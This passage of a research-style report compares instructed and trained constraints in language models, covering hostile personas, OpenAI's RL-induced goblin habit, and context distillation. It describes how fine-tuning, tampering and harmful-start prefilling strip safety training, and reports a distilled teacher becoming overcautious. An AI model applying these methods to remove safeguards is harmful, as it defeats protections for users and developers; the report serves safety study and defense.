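| Gemma 2 27B, trained | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 0.050 | 0.230 | 0.246 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 0.067 | 0.128 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.086 | 0.132 | 0.155 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.072 | 0.099 | 0.151 |

Training protected the largest model well against most personas, but the fictional character persona still made the model's choices almost four times as harmful. In the two smaller models, training gave no clear protection against that persona.

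Singh repeated the experiment on the 27B model with 205 dilemmas and five training runs, this time including hostile personas in a quarter of the training games. The personas raised the harm score by 0.175 in the original model and by only 0.030 in the model trained with moral rewards. With random rewards, the increase was 0.168, so exposure to hostile personas alone didn't protect the model. A named character still raised the morally trained model's score from 0.045 to 0.167, but an unnamed fictional role had almost no effect.

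Along with this protection, the 27B model lost accuracy on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgment. Its score on 200 questions fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. A control version trained on the same game without a moral reward scored 77.5%, which suggests that the moral reward caused the loss rather than training in general. The smaller models didn't lose accuracy on this test.

Singh also tried an instructed defense, a safety directive placed before the hostile persona. It reduced the fictional character's effect by 1% to 14% in the 27B models, but increased it more often than not in the smaller models. This was a hard test for the directive because Singh put the hostile persona in the system message too. Training a model to rank system messages above user messages would not have led it to favor the directive over the persona.

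## How easily can each kind of constraint be removed?

A developer may want to remove a constraint that turns out to be a mistake, and other people may want to remove one the developer wants to keep. The developer can easily remove an instruction, but whether anyone else can depends on who controls the prompt. A trained constraint isn't a line of text that can be deleted, so the developer may struggle to undo it, yet later training can destroy it even unintentionally.

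### How ChatGPT came to talk about goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1, the newest model behind ChatGPT, was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that when the company checked the model's verbal habits, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

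Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and OpenAI traced them to Nerdy, an optional personality whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average response without it.

The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI had also used RL to train its models to play this personality well. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same tasks without those words. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model learned a general habit. As training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

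According to OpenAI, a feedback loop can then strengthen such a habit:

1. The reward favors playful answers, and some of these happen to mention goblins.
2. RL makes answers of this kind more likely, so the model writes about goblins more often during training.
3. The company reuses some of the model's answers as examples for SFT.
4. SFT teaches the model to imitate those examples, goblins included, and the habit grows stronger.

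A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5, the next model, found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This supports the explanation, although OpenAI doesn't report training a version without those examples to see whether the habit disappeared.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and mentions of goblins rose again even though that model never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then resorted to instructing GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming assistant, not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this rule appeared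 twice in the prompt. OpenAI hasn't published figures on how well it worked.

By contrast, Anthropic removed the word limits it had added to Claude Code's prompt after four days, and that was enough because the weights had never changed. A reversible change can still last a long time if nobody decides to reverse it. Anthropic took almost five weeks to undo its cut in Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, which was also only a setting. For OpenAI, finding the cause and deciding to act were not enough, because the habit was already in the next model.

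A developer can go back to weights saved before a mistake, but loses everything the model has learned since. Keeping a constraint in a separate LoRA adapter avoids this problem, because the developer can detach the adapter. But a separate adapter wouldn't stop the loop above if the developer trained the next model on the adapted model's answers.

### Who can delete an instruction

| How people use the model | Who controls the prompt | Who can change the weights |
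|---|---|---|
| The company's own app | The company | The company |
| An API | The developer who builds on it | The company, or customers through a fine-tuning service if it offers one |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

In a company's app, users can argue against the system prompt but can't delete it. Developers who use the API don't get that prompt, so Anthropic's faulty word limits never affected them. This also means a company can't rely on the prompt to stop products built on the API from giving dangerous help. It has to train the model to refuse, or use separate software to check requests and answers.

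In Codex, GPT-5.5 runs on OpenAI's servers, but the program that sends it the prompt runs on the user's computer. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin rule. Removing that rule is harmless, but a safety rule in the same place would be just as easy to remove.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps some control over the weights. The customer supplies the examples, but the company does the training, so it can screen the data, add safety examples and test the result. It can do none of this once it has released the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on protections that a developer can build into a model before release.

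### Losing safety by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary datasets with no harmful content, and both models became more willing to answer harmful requests. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, 31.8% of its responses to such requests received the highest harmfulness rating. Mixing in 250 to 1,000 safety examples lowered this to about 20%, which was still above the original level. A small amount of deliberately harmful training data removed nearly all of the safety training.

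In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the Alpaca experiment on newer models. They trained either all the weights or a LoRA adapter, then measured how often the models answered harmful requests and how well the models did on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Training on harmless examples | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests answered (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, harmful requests answered (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU (%) |
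|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| 100, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| 100, LoRA | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| 5,000, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| 5,000, LoRA | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. With about 10,000 refusals added, Llama answered none of the harmful requests at first, but it answered 59.6% of them after training on 100 harmless examples. With 256 refusals added, the rate rose from 0% to 85.7%, higher than the rate for the model without extra safety training.

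The Llama figures for training all weights probably overstate the risk to a careful developer. After 5,000 examples, the model scored 28% on a test where guessing gives 25%, and few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability. The Qwen result is more worrying. After 100 examples, the model had lost less than 5 points on MMLU, so a developer who tested only its abilities might not have noticed that it now answered most harmful requests.

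Models that people have published seem to lose less safety. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B scored on average 4.9 points lower for safety than Meta's chat version. However, one of the eight is Meta's base model, which never had that chat training. Without it, the average drop is 3.1 points, most of it from a single model. In a second family based on Qwen3 1.7B, average safety did not fall.

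This is some evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always ruin a model's safety, but the measure may not be very sensitive. Someone had deliberately removed the refusals from one of the eight Llama models, yet it scored only 1.9 points below the original. Han and Takahashi also favored models with good documentation, whose makers may have been more careful than most.

The kind of later training matters as well. Cho and colleagues, who found that RL with checkable answers hardly affects safety, also derived a formula for the change at RL's optimum:

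change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E(w)

Here s is how safe an approach is, and w is the weight RL gives it, which grows with the approach's success rate. The covariance and the average are taken over the approaches the original model would have used. The covariance is zero if an approach's success is unrelated to its safety.

Comparing three of the models is fairer than comparing the averages across all of them, because these three started from the same Qwen model with 32 billion weights. On 1,000 harmful requests, the original gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time. This rose to 15.7% after RL, and to 27.5% and 50.3% in the two models trained by SFT. But RL raised the model's score on AIME 2024 only from 13.3% to 16.7%, while the SFT models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. The RL model may have stayed safer partly because training had barely changed it.

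Later training can weaken instructed constraints too, as it did when Tang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics.

### Removing safety on purpose

Hossain and colleagues measured the effects of deliberately trying to remove safety training. They tested 21 open-weight models, most with 8 billion weights or fewer, against nine kinds of modification. For each one, they searched for the settings that damaged safety most while lowering the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. They then rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for answers that complied in a specific and convincing way.

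Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of modification. The limit on lost ability makes this result more convincing than a count of refusals, because a badly damaged model may agree to help with something dangerous and then write nonsense. In a smaller test, larger models were no safer, with Qwen3 32B reaching 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reaching 0.93.

Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage. Llama 3 8B's harmfulness score averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious modification. The 0.35 is close to a worst case for harmless fine-tuning, because the researchers chose the training settings that made the model most harmful.

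### Why so little training can undo so much

A refusal usually starts with words such as "I cannot", and the rest of the answer follows from them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes these first few words. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful start) × P(harmful continuation | harmful start)

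Suppose a model begins a compliant answer to 80% of harmful requests and finishes 95% of the answers it begins. If training cuts the 80% to 1% and leaves the 95% unchanged, the model gives a harmful answer to less than 1% of these requests. To undo this, later training only has to change the first few words of the model's responses back.

Their experiments fit this account. The base version of Llama 2 7B, without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%. The chat version, which normally refused everything in the test, gave harmful answers 42% to 57% of the time when its answer already began with compliant text.

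Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to stop a harmful answer once it has started. The example refusals people write don't start halfway through a harmful answer. In RL, a model that refuses from the first word almost never produces a harmful start, so training almost never penalizes it for continuing one. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that the first words of an answer influence the prediction of every later word, so training has a stronger effect on how the model handles them.

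In a related explanation, Guo, Chen and colleagues propose that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognize a harmful request but breaks the link between recognizing it and refusing. In their fine-tuned Llama model, the internal signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but a stronger signal for compliance overtook it. Copying the safe model's last-layer internal state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This result is weak evidence for their explanation, because the last-layer state almost completely determines the next word.

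The ease of restoring safety is better evidence that the model could still recognize dangerous requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought harmful answers down to 0%, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model what is dangerous. However, a rate of 0% doesn't rule out that the model refuses too much, as s1.1-7B did after training on ten harmful requests.

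Changes to the first few words of an answer probably explain only part of the damage to safety. When Guo, Chen and colleagues started the answers of two damaged Llama models with a refusal, harmful answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other possible explanations. Safety may depend on a small share of the weights, for example, or a model may tend to return to what it learned in pretraining because that involved so much more data. A few unusual examples in the harmless data may also conflict directly with safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested this last explanation by choosing the examples that should conflict with safety least. The models still answered 53% to 71% of harmful requests, so conflict can explain only some of the damage.

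Refusing depends heavily on how an answer starts, while a goblin can appear in any sentence. This may also help explain why OpenAI's goblins lasted while safety training is so fragile. Another difference is that OpenAI had to remove one habit without harming anything else, whereas someone who strips out safety training can accept some damage.

### Attempts to make safety last

Safety training that is too shallow can be made to reach further into the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, along with the model's own answers to harmless requests. When they started its answers with 40 tokens of harmful text, it continued 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% without this training. Its win rate against an older model on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Later fine-tuning on harmless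 data damaged its safety less than before, but deliberately harmful training still made it unsafe.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) extends the effect of safety training further into the answer by organizing DPO in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, models trained this way suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as models trained with standard DPO. Stronger suppression helps when an answer has already started unsafely, but this result doesn't show that the training would survive later fine-tuning.

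Another approach is to protect the first few words during the later fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the training objective so that the model could learn freely from most of each example, but was pushed less and less to change the probabilities of the first five tokens once they had shifted by a certain amount. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on three harmless tasks. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful requests.

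| Task | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Harmful answers, first words protected (%) | Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | Task score, first words protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing conversations | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The method kept most of the safety with little loss of performance on the first two tasks. Performance fell most in mathematics, where ordinary fine-tuning had hardly harmed safety. A Gemma model of similar size lost no performance in mathematics, so the loss isn't inevitable. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) develops a similar idea, but protects the words on which the safety-trained and base models differ most, such as words typical of refusals.

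Protecting the first words also worked against deliberately harmful data, which makes the method useful for a company that runs a fine-tuning service. The method can't protect downloaded weights, because someone who wants to remove the safety training can use the ordinary objective instead. Training a LoRA adapter has the same weakness, although in Guo, Chen and colleagues' tests it preserved both safety and ability better than training every weight did.

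For open-weight models, the protection has to be in the weights from the start, and the results so far are poor. Hossain and colleagues tested several published methods that train a model to resist tampering. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score of Llama 3 8B from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any tampering. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Two other methods left Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of 7% to 9%, slightly below chance, and still didn't prevent high harmfulness scores. Most of the remaining methods barely affected how well malicious modification worked.

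Hossain and colleagues first used the settings recommended in each method's original paper, so better settings might help. When they tuned two methods against a much weaker form of tampering, one, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Tuning also reduced the drop in Llama 3 8B's MMLU-Pro score under Booster from 14 points to 8. Against full-strength tampering, though, harmfulness scores stayed at 0.82 or higher. These methods may therefore reduce accidental damage or stop a half-hearted attempt at tampering, but not a determined attempt.

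A company that receives a model with weakened safety can also try to repair it. Han and Takahashi look for a direction in the original model's internal signals that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They turn it into a patch, a small addition to the weights that needs no training and works on any model descended from the same original. In the Llama 3.2 1B family, the patch raised safety by about 8.5 points, more than the models had lost, with little change in needless refusals or general ability. In the Qwen3 family, safety gains came with a larger increase in needless refusals and a greater loss of general ability. The operator can remove the patch if it causes problems, but so can anyone else who has the model's files.

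## Can an instruction be moved into the weights without loss?

A developer with a working prompt may still want to train the behavior into the weights, so that requests don't need to include the prompt and customers can't lose the behavior by omitting it. Context distillation does this by training a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. According to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), early work distilled fixed texts, such as a constitution or a persona. Later work also used the method to teach reasoning and new facts. CRISP uses a variant to train models to be brief, and the first stage of Maiya and colleagues' character training uses a closely related method.

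### Teacher and student

In its simplest form, context distillation uses two copies of one model. The teacher receives the instruction s and the user's request x, and keeps its original weights θ. The student receives only x, and training changes its weights to θ′.

1. One of the copies writes a response to x.
2. Both copies read the response token by token. At each point, each copy gives its probabilities for the next token.
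3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. After many requests, the developer drops s and deploys the student.

The usual measure of the gap is the KL divergence, so training minimizes

KL( p(y | s, x; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ′) )

For a single token, KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p(t) × ln[p(t) / q(t)] over all possible tokens t. Suppose the instruction is to leave out pleasantries, and a user asks whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine. The first word might have these probabilities:

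| First word | Teacher, with the instruction (%) | Student before training (%) | Student after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 90 | 20 | 85 |
| "Great" (as in "Great question!") | 2 | 50 | 5 |
| "The" | 8 | 30 | 10 |

Before training, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.5) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.3), or about 1.18. After training, it falls to about 0.015, and the student rarely opens with a pleasantry even though its prompt no longer forbids one.

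If the divergence reached zero for every request, the student without the instruction would answer exactly as the teacher does with it. It would follow the rule equally often, make the same mistakes and get the same test scores. Even perfect distillation would therefore preserve the loss of capability that the instruction causes and make it permanent.

### Whose text the student learns from

In off-policy distillation, the student trains on responses the teacher generated, such as "Yes, the Danube is more than twice as long", which the student would seldom have produced itself. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the responses and the teacher only supplies corrections, as *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) describes. If the student starts with "Great question!", for example, it learns that the teacher would almost never have started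 that way.

On-policy methods also often reverse the divergence, to KL(student ‖ teacher). In the example, the reversed divergence starts at about 1.71, mostly because of "Great", whereas most of the original divergence comes from "Yes". Minimizing the original divergence trains the student to cover everything the teacher might write, while minimizing the reversed one mainly trains it to avoid what the teacher wouldn't write.

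On-policy training should disturb other abilities less, because the student adjusts answers it already gives and so can learn the task without moving far from the original model. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the distance between the trained and original models on the new task predicts how much the model forgets, and that on-policy methods reach the same performance with a smaller distance. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the advantage of RL over SFT to RL's on-policy data. It found that training on answers written by the starting model wasn't enough, but that using fresh answers in every pass over the data removed much of the forgetting. That may be why Fu and colleagues' safety training, in which the model writes new answers as it learns, did better than training on answers it had written beforehand.

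However, both of those studies are largely about RL and SFT. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation on responses written by the teacher with distillation on responses written by the student, in 1,200 training runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B. The median difference in scores on general tests was less than one point. The choice mattered more for learning the task. When the task contradicted a habit, as arithmetic in base 9 does, students trained on the teacher's text gained a median of 8 points more.

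This matters for behavioral constraints because many of them contradict a model's habits. A student that nearly always opens with a pleasantry produces few examples of what should follow a plain opening. But the teacher in these runs was given a worked solution to each problem rather than a general rule, so the result may not apply to behavioral constraints. Models trained with ordinary SFT on the same solutions usually learned the most, but they lost 3 to 21 points on general tests.

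The best method may also depend on what the prompt contains. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a student trained with the reversed divergence followed a step-by-step procedure perfectly but got most of the facts wrong, such as giving 0135 where the table had 8135. A student trained with the divergence in its original direction learned the facts. A system prompt often contains both rules for behavior and facts, such as a company's prices, and one training run may not transfer both equally well.

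### Two system prompts without the prompt

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the main test of on-policy distillation for system prompts, using one medical prompt and one safety prompt. The medical prompt tells the model to analyze the options carefully and explain its choice when answering multiple-choice medical questions. The safety prompt gives five guidelines for evaluating statements, such as separating fact from opinion and recognizing sarcasm, and the model's task is to decide whether a text is offensive or hateful, not whether to refuse a request. Both prompts came from a method that searches for wording that improves results, so neither resembles a constraint that competes with the task.

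| Accuracy (%) | No prompt | Prompt in place | Distilled off-policy | Distilled on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

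On average, the on-policy students beat the prompted models by 8 points. A perfect copy of the teacher would only match it, so something other than the prompt's content must have helped. The students practiced on questions from the same datasets, which may have made their answers more consistent or easier for the scoring program to read. The 3B model's 30.7% on yes-or-no questions suggests that the program couldn't read many of its answers. Ye and colleagues also averaged each student's three best versions, chosen by their scores on the test itself.

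A later study, *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found no such advantage. It built on the same code and data but averaged the last three versions of each model instead of the best three. It also restored the prompt after training.

| Accuracy (%) | Original, no prompt | Original, with prompt | Distilled, no prompt | Distilled, prompt restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
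| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, medical | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 74.1 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 60.8 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 66.9 | 75.7 | 73.3 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, safety | 79.3 | 79.9 | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Average | 66.2 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 72.1 |

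Here distillation kept about four fifths of the prompt's benefit, and the distilled model beat the prompted one in only one of eight cases. Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline, because the prompted versions of the three models both studies tested scored 5 points higher in Wang and colleagues' runs. Although Wang and colleagues trained each model only once, their figures are probably the better guide because they didn't choose versions by test score.

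One row is almost a neutral control. The medical prompt for Qwen3 8B was just "You are a helpful assistant," which gave the student practically nothing to learn. Accuracy still fell by 2 points. On 500 questions that drop could be chance, but it is about what one would expect if training itself slightly damages the model.

The evidence conflicts on whether distilling a prompt into a model hurts its performance on unrelated tasks. Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from a 7B Qwen model into 3B students, then tested them on the medical questions. The on-policy student kept roughly its original accuracy, while the off-policy student ended about 4 points lower. When they distilled hints for games and mathematics instead of system prompts, on-policy students lost at most 0.6 points on IFEval and off-policy students lost up to 2.2. But when Wang and colleagues distilled the medical prompt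 into Llama 3.1 8B on-policy, its accuracy on the safety task fell substantially over 100 training steps, twice as many as Ye and colleagues used. On-policy training evidently doesn't protect other abilities if it goes on long enough.

### When the prompt comes back

Restoring the prompt lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on medical questions from 74.8% to 65.3%, even though the prompt only repeats what the model has learned. The original model scored well above 65.3% with the same prompt. Nearly 60 of the 500 answers changed from right to wrong, and about 11 changed from wrong to right.

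Wang and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and task, including two simple puzzle games and mathematics, and counted 8 in which restoring the prompt did harm. The system prompts did less damage than this count suggests. Restoring them lowered accuracy by half a point on average across the eight cases in the table, and only the 3B Llama model lost more than about 2 points. In the games, where the prompt gave strategy advice, the win rate fell by 11 to 18 points in three cases and rose by 13 in the fourth.

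Their main measure, the share of correct answers that turn wrong when the prompt returns, also exaggerates the problem when the model picks its words partly at random, because two runs would differ even without the prompt. For Qwen3-1.7B in mathematics, this share was 15.9%, but accuracy stayed at about 62% because just as many answers went from wrong to right.

The likely cause is that training only checks how the student behaves without the prompt, so it doesn't constrain how the student behaves when the instruction is also present. A model that has learned to skip pleasantries might answer only "Yes" if it is told again to skip them.

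A model can easily end up with the same rule in both its training and its prompt. A company may train a rule into a new model but leave the old sentence in its app's prompt, or an API customer may write a rule without knowing that the model already has it. A developer who tests each version separately would miss any harm from the combination. How often the combination causes harm is unknown for rules about tone or refusals, since none of the prompts in these experiments was a rule of that kind.

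Wang and colleagues' remedy adds a second term to the training objective:

KL( p(y | x; θ′) ‖ p(y | s, x; θ) ) + β × KL( p(y | x; θ′) ‖ p(y | s, x; θ′) )

The first term is ordinary on-policy distillation. The second penalizes the student for answering differently with the prompt than without it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The second term treats the student's prompt-free answers as fixed, so only its behavior with the prompt has to adjust. With this penalty, the 3B Llama model scored 75.3% on medical questions with the prompt restored and 74.7% without it. The penalty hurt performance where the prompt was still useful. In one game, a small model's win rate with the prompt restored fell from 86.5% to 70.1%.

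The remedy also carries a risk that they didn't test. It teaches a model that a particular prompt should make no difference, so if the developer later edits a rule in that prompt, the model might pay less attention to the change.

### Adapters in under a second

Context distillation normally needs a new training run for every prompt. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train a second network to predict the result of that run. The language model reads a text once, and the second network turns the model's activations into a LoRA adapter. They trained this network on about 3.2 million texts, with the same objective as ordinary context distillation. The trained network produces an adapter for a new text in less than a second, while distillation takes 40 seconds to several minutes.

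Doc-to-LoRA works fairly well for knowledge. A Gemma model with 2 billion weights answered reading questions with the adapter instead of the passage, and its score was 82.5% of what it got when it could see the passage. Charakorn and colleagues call safety prompts "prime candidates" for the method but didn't test any.

Two of their side experiments give reason for caution. In one, they made an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and asked the model questions without the passage. It scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in the prompt and 0.211 when the sentence was distilled in the ordinary way. They suggest that the network has learned to treat every question as being about the text it has just read. In the other, they made an adapter from the question and left the passage in the prompt. The model often gave the answer within long sentences, although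 the questions in their examples include an instruction to output only the answer. The adapter seems to have kept the topic of the question but lost the format instruction.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) improved on this design in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, but they also tested their version on questions about documents, and it still does worse than a model that reads the document.

Only Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, have tried generated adapters on behavioral rules. Their network reads a set of safety policies, on topics such as privacy and misinformation, and produces one adapter for whichever policies the developer switches on. PRISM, by comparison, could only turn a single persona adapter on or off. With all policies on, a 7-billion-weight reasoning model gave safe answers to 97.6% of harmful requests, compared with 80.0% originally, 93.6% with the policies in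 the prompt and 97.0% with ordinary training. A smaller model improved from 70.8% to 90.1%. (The two prompted scores match, digit for digit, those of a different condition elsewhere in the paper, so one pair may be a copying error.)

Switching off two policies at once mostly reduced the model's reasoning about those two, even though training had included no examples of such pairs. But all the policies had appeared in training, so the experiment doesn't show that the network can handle a newly written rule. Pathmanathan and Huang measured safe answers and mentions of the policies, but not needless refusals or the capability cost.

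### What the student inherits

A developer can keep some of the teacher's lapses from reaching the student by discarding bad answers before training. Lee, Park and colleagues kept only answers that passed a safety filter. *Latent Harness* (2026) distills seven short instructions into shifts of a frozen model's internal signals, using only the teacher's correct answers. Filtering is harder in on-policy training because the teacher never writes a complete answer that a filter could reject.

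The student may also learn unjustified confidence from the teacher. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that this kind of training can make models express less uncertainty while they reason, and warns that they may then give wrong answers too confidently. A plausible reason is that a teacher with extra information expresses less uncertainty, and the student learns to do the same without having that information. A prompt that only sets a rule should cause less overconfidence than one that contains answers.

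There is direct evidence that students inherit their teachers' capability losses. On hard competition mathematics, CRISP's distilled Qwen3-8B lost at least as much accuracy as the prompted version, while writing even shorter answers. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher with a safety constitution in its prompt gave answers that were too short and cautious, and that the reversed divergence amplified this problem in the student. This is plausible because that divergence concentrates on what the teacher avoids.

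In that study, the researchers repair the teacher before the student learns from it. They fine-tune the teacher, with the constitution in its prompt, on the original model's ordinary answers, so that it learns to keep its usual style while reading the rules. They also include safe answers from stronger models, which the original model rewrites in its own words. A developer could apply the same principle with less effort by measuring how much a prompt worsens the model's answers, and improving its wording, before distilling it.

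A student model trained to reproduce a prompt's effects doesn't always show the same loss of capability. With Hu and colleagues' persona adapter, Llama 3.1 8B avoided the large drop in MMLU scores that the persona prompts caused, but the adapter also didn't reproduce the prompts' extra refusals of harmful requests.

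## What should be instructed and what trained in a deployed frontier model?

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. It found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

### What Anthropic cut from Claude Code's prompt

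The clearest example is the rule on code comments. The old prompt told the model to write none by default, and never more than one short line. The new prompt tells it to match the surrounding code, including how many comments that code has. Anthropic adopted the strict rule because older models often wrote incorrect comments. It accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, since some users want full documentation and some complicated code needs a long explanation. Anthropic says newer models can make this decision without the rule.

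Anthropic's second reason is that rules from different sources conflict. In transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, it found single requests that told the model both to document its code as appropriate and not to add comments. These instructions came from the system prompt, the user and "skills", which are instruction files for particular kinds of work. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to use some of its reasoning on the conflict.

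In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that some instructions in the old prompt were right about 90% of the time and wrong otherwise. One instruction was to always check changes to the part of a program that users see, which wastes time if the user only wants a word replaced. The team replaced it with advice to run the program after larger changes. Wu wasn't satisfied with that version either, because it doesn't define a large change.

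The team also removed repeated instructions, which older models had sometimes needed. It removed examples too, because it found that they limited what the newer models would try. The advice on examples had changed quickly, since Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from around the launch of Claude Sonnet 4.5, still strongly recommended them. Claude Code now has a different prompt for each model, and older models still get the full one.

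Anthropic gave up less instruction than the 80% figure suggests, because it moved some of the text instead of deleting it. Instructions for reviewing and checking code are now in skills, which the model loads when it needs them. The model also looks up the full descriptions of some tools only when it is about to use them.

Finding no measurable loss doesn't show that the old prompt had been making the models worse at programming. Anthropic didn't publish the scores or say how small a loss its evaluations could detect, and earlier in the year its tests had missed the harm from Claude Code's word limits for weeks. Wu told Willison that the team doesn't have "complete confidence" that a change to the prompt improves the output.

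OpenAI does report a gain from leaner system prompts. In a sample of its own coding tests, scores rose by roughly 10–15% while total tokens fell by 41–66%, according to its GPT-5.6 guide, which Willison quotes. These are also a company's own figures, and the sample may not be typical of all its tests. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* had already recommended shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome rather than the process.

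Wu describes training Claude to make good assumptions when a request leaves things out, and neither company says it trained the deleted rules into the weights one by one. The more general approach makes sense, because a trained ban on comments would have been wrong in the same cases as the instructed ban and much harder to change. For rules like this, the alternative to a long prompt is a model that can tell from context what the user wants.

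### Fixed rules and adjustable defaults

Companies also publish documents that set out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) explains that the spec contains a small set of rules that customers can't change and a larger set of defaults that they can.

| Kind of rule | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Neither users nor developers | Refusing to help make a bomb |
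| User-level default | Users or developers, but only with an explicit instruction | Being truthful and objective |
| Guideline-level default | Users or developers, even by implication | Tone and style |

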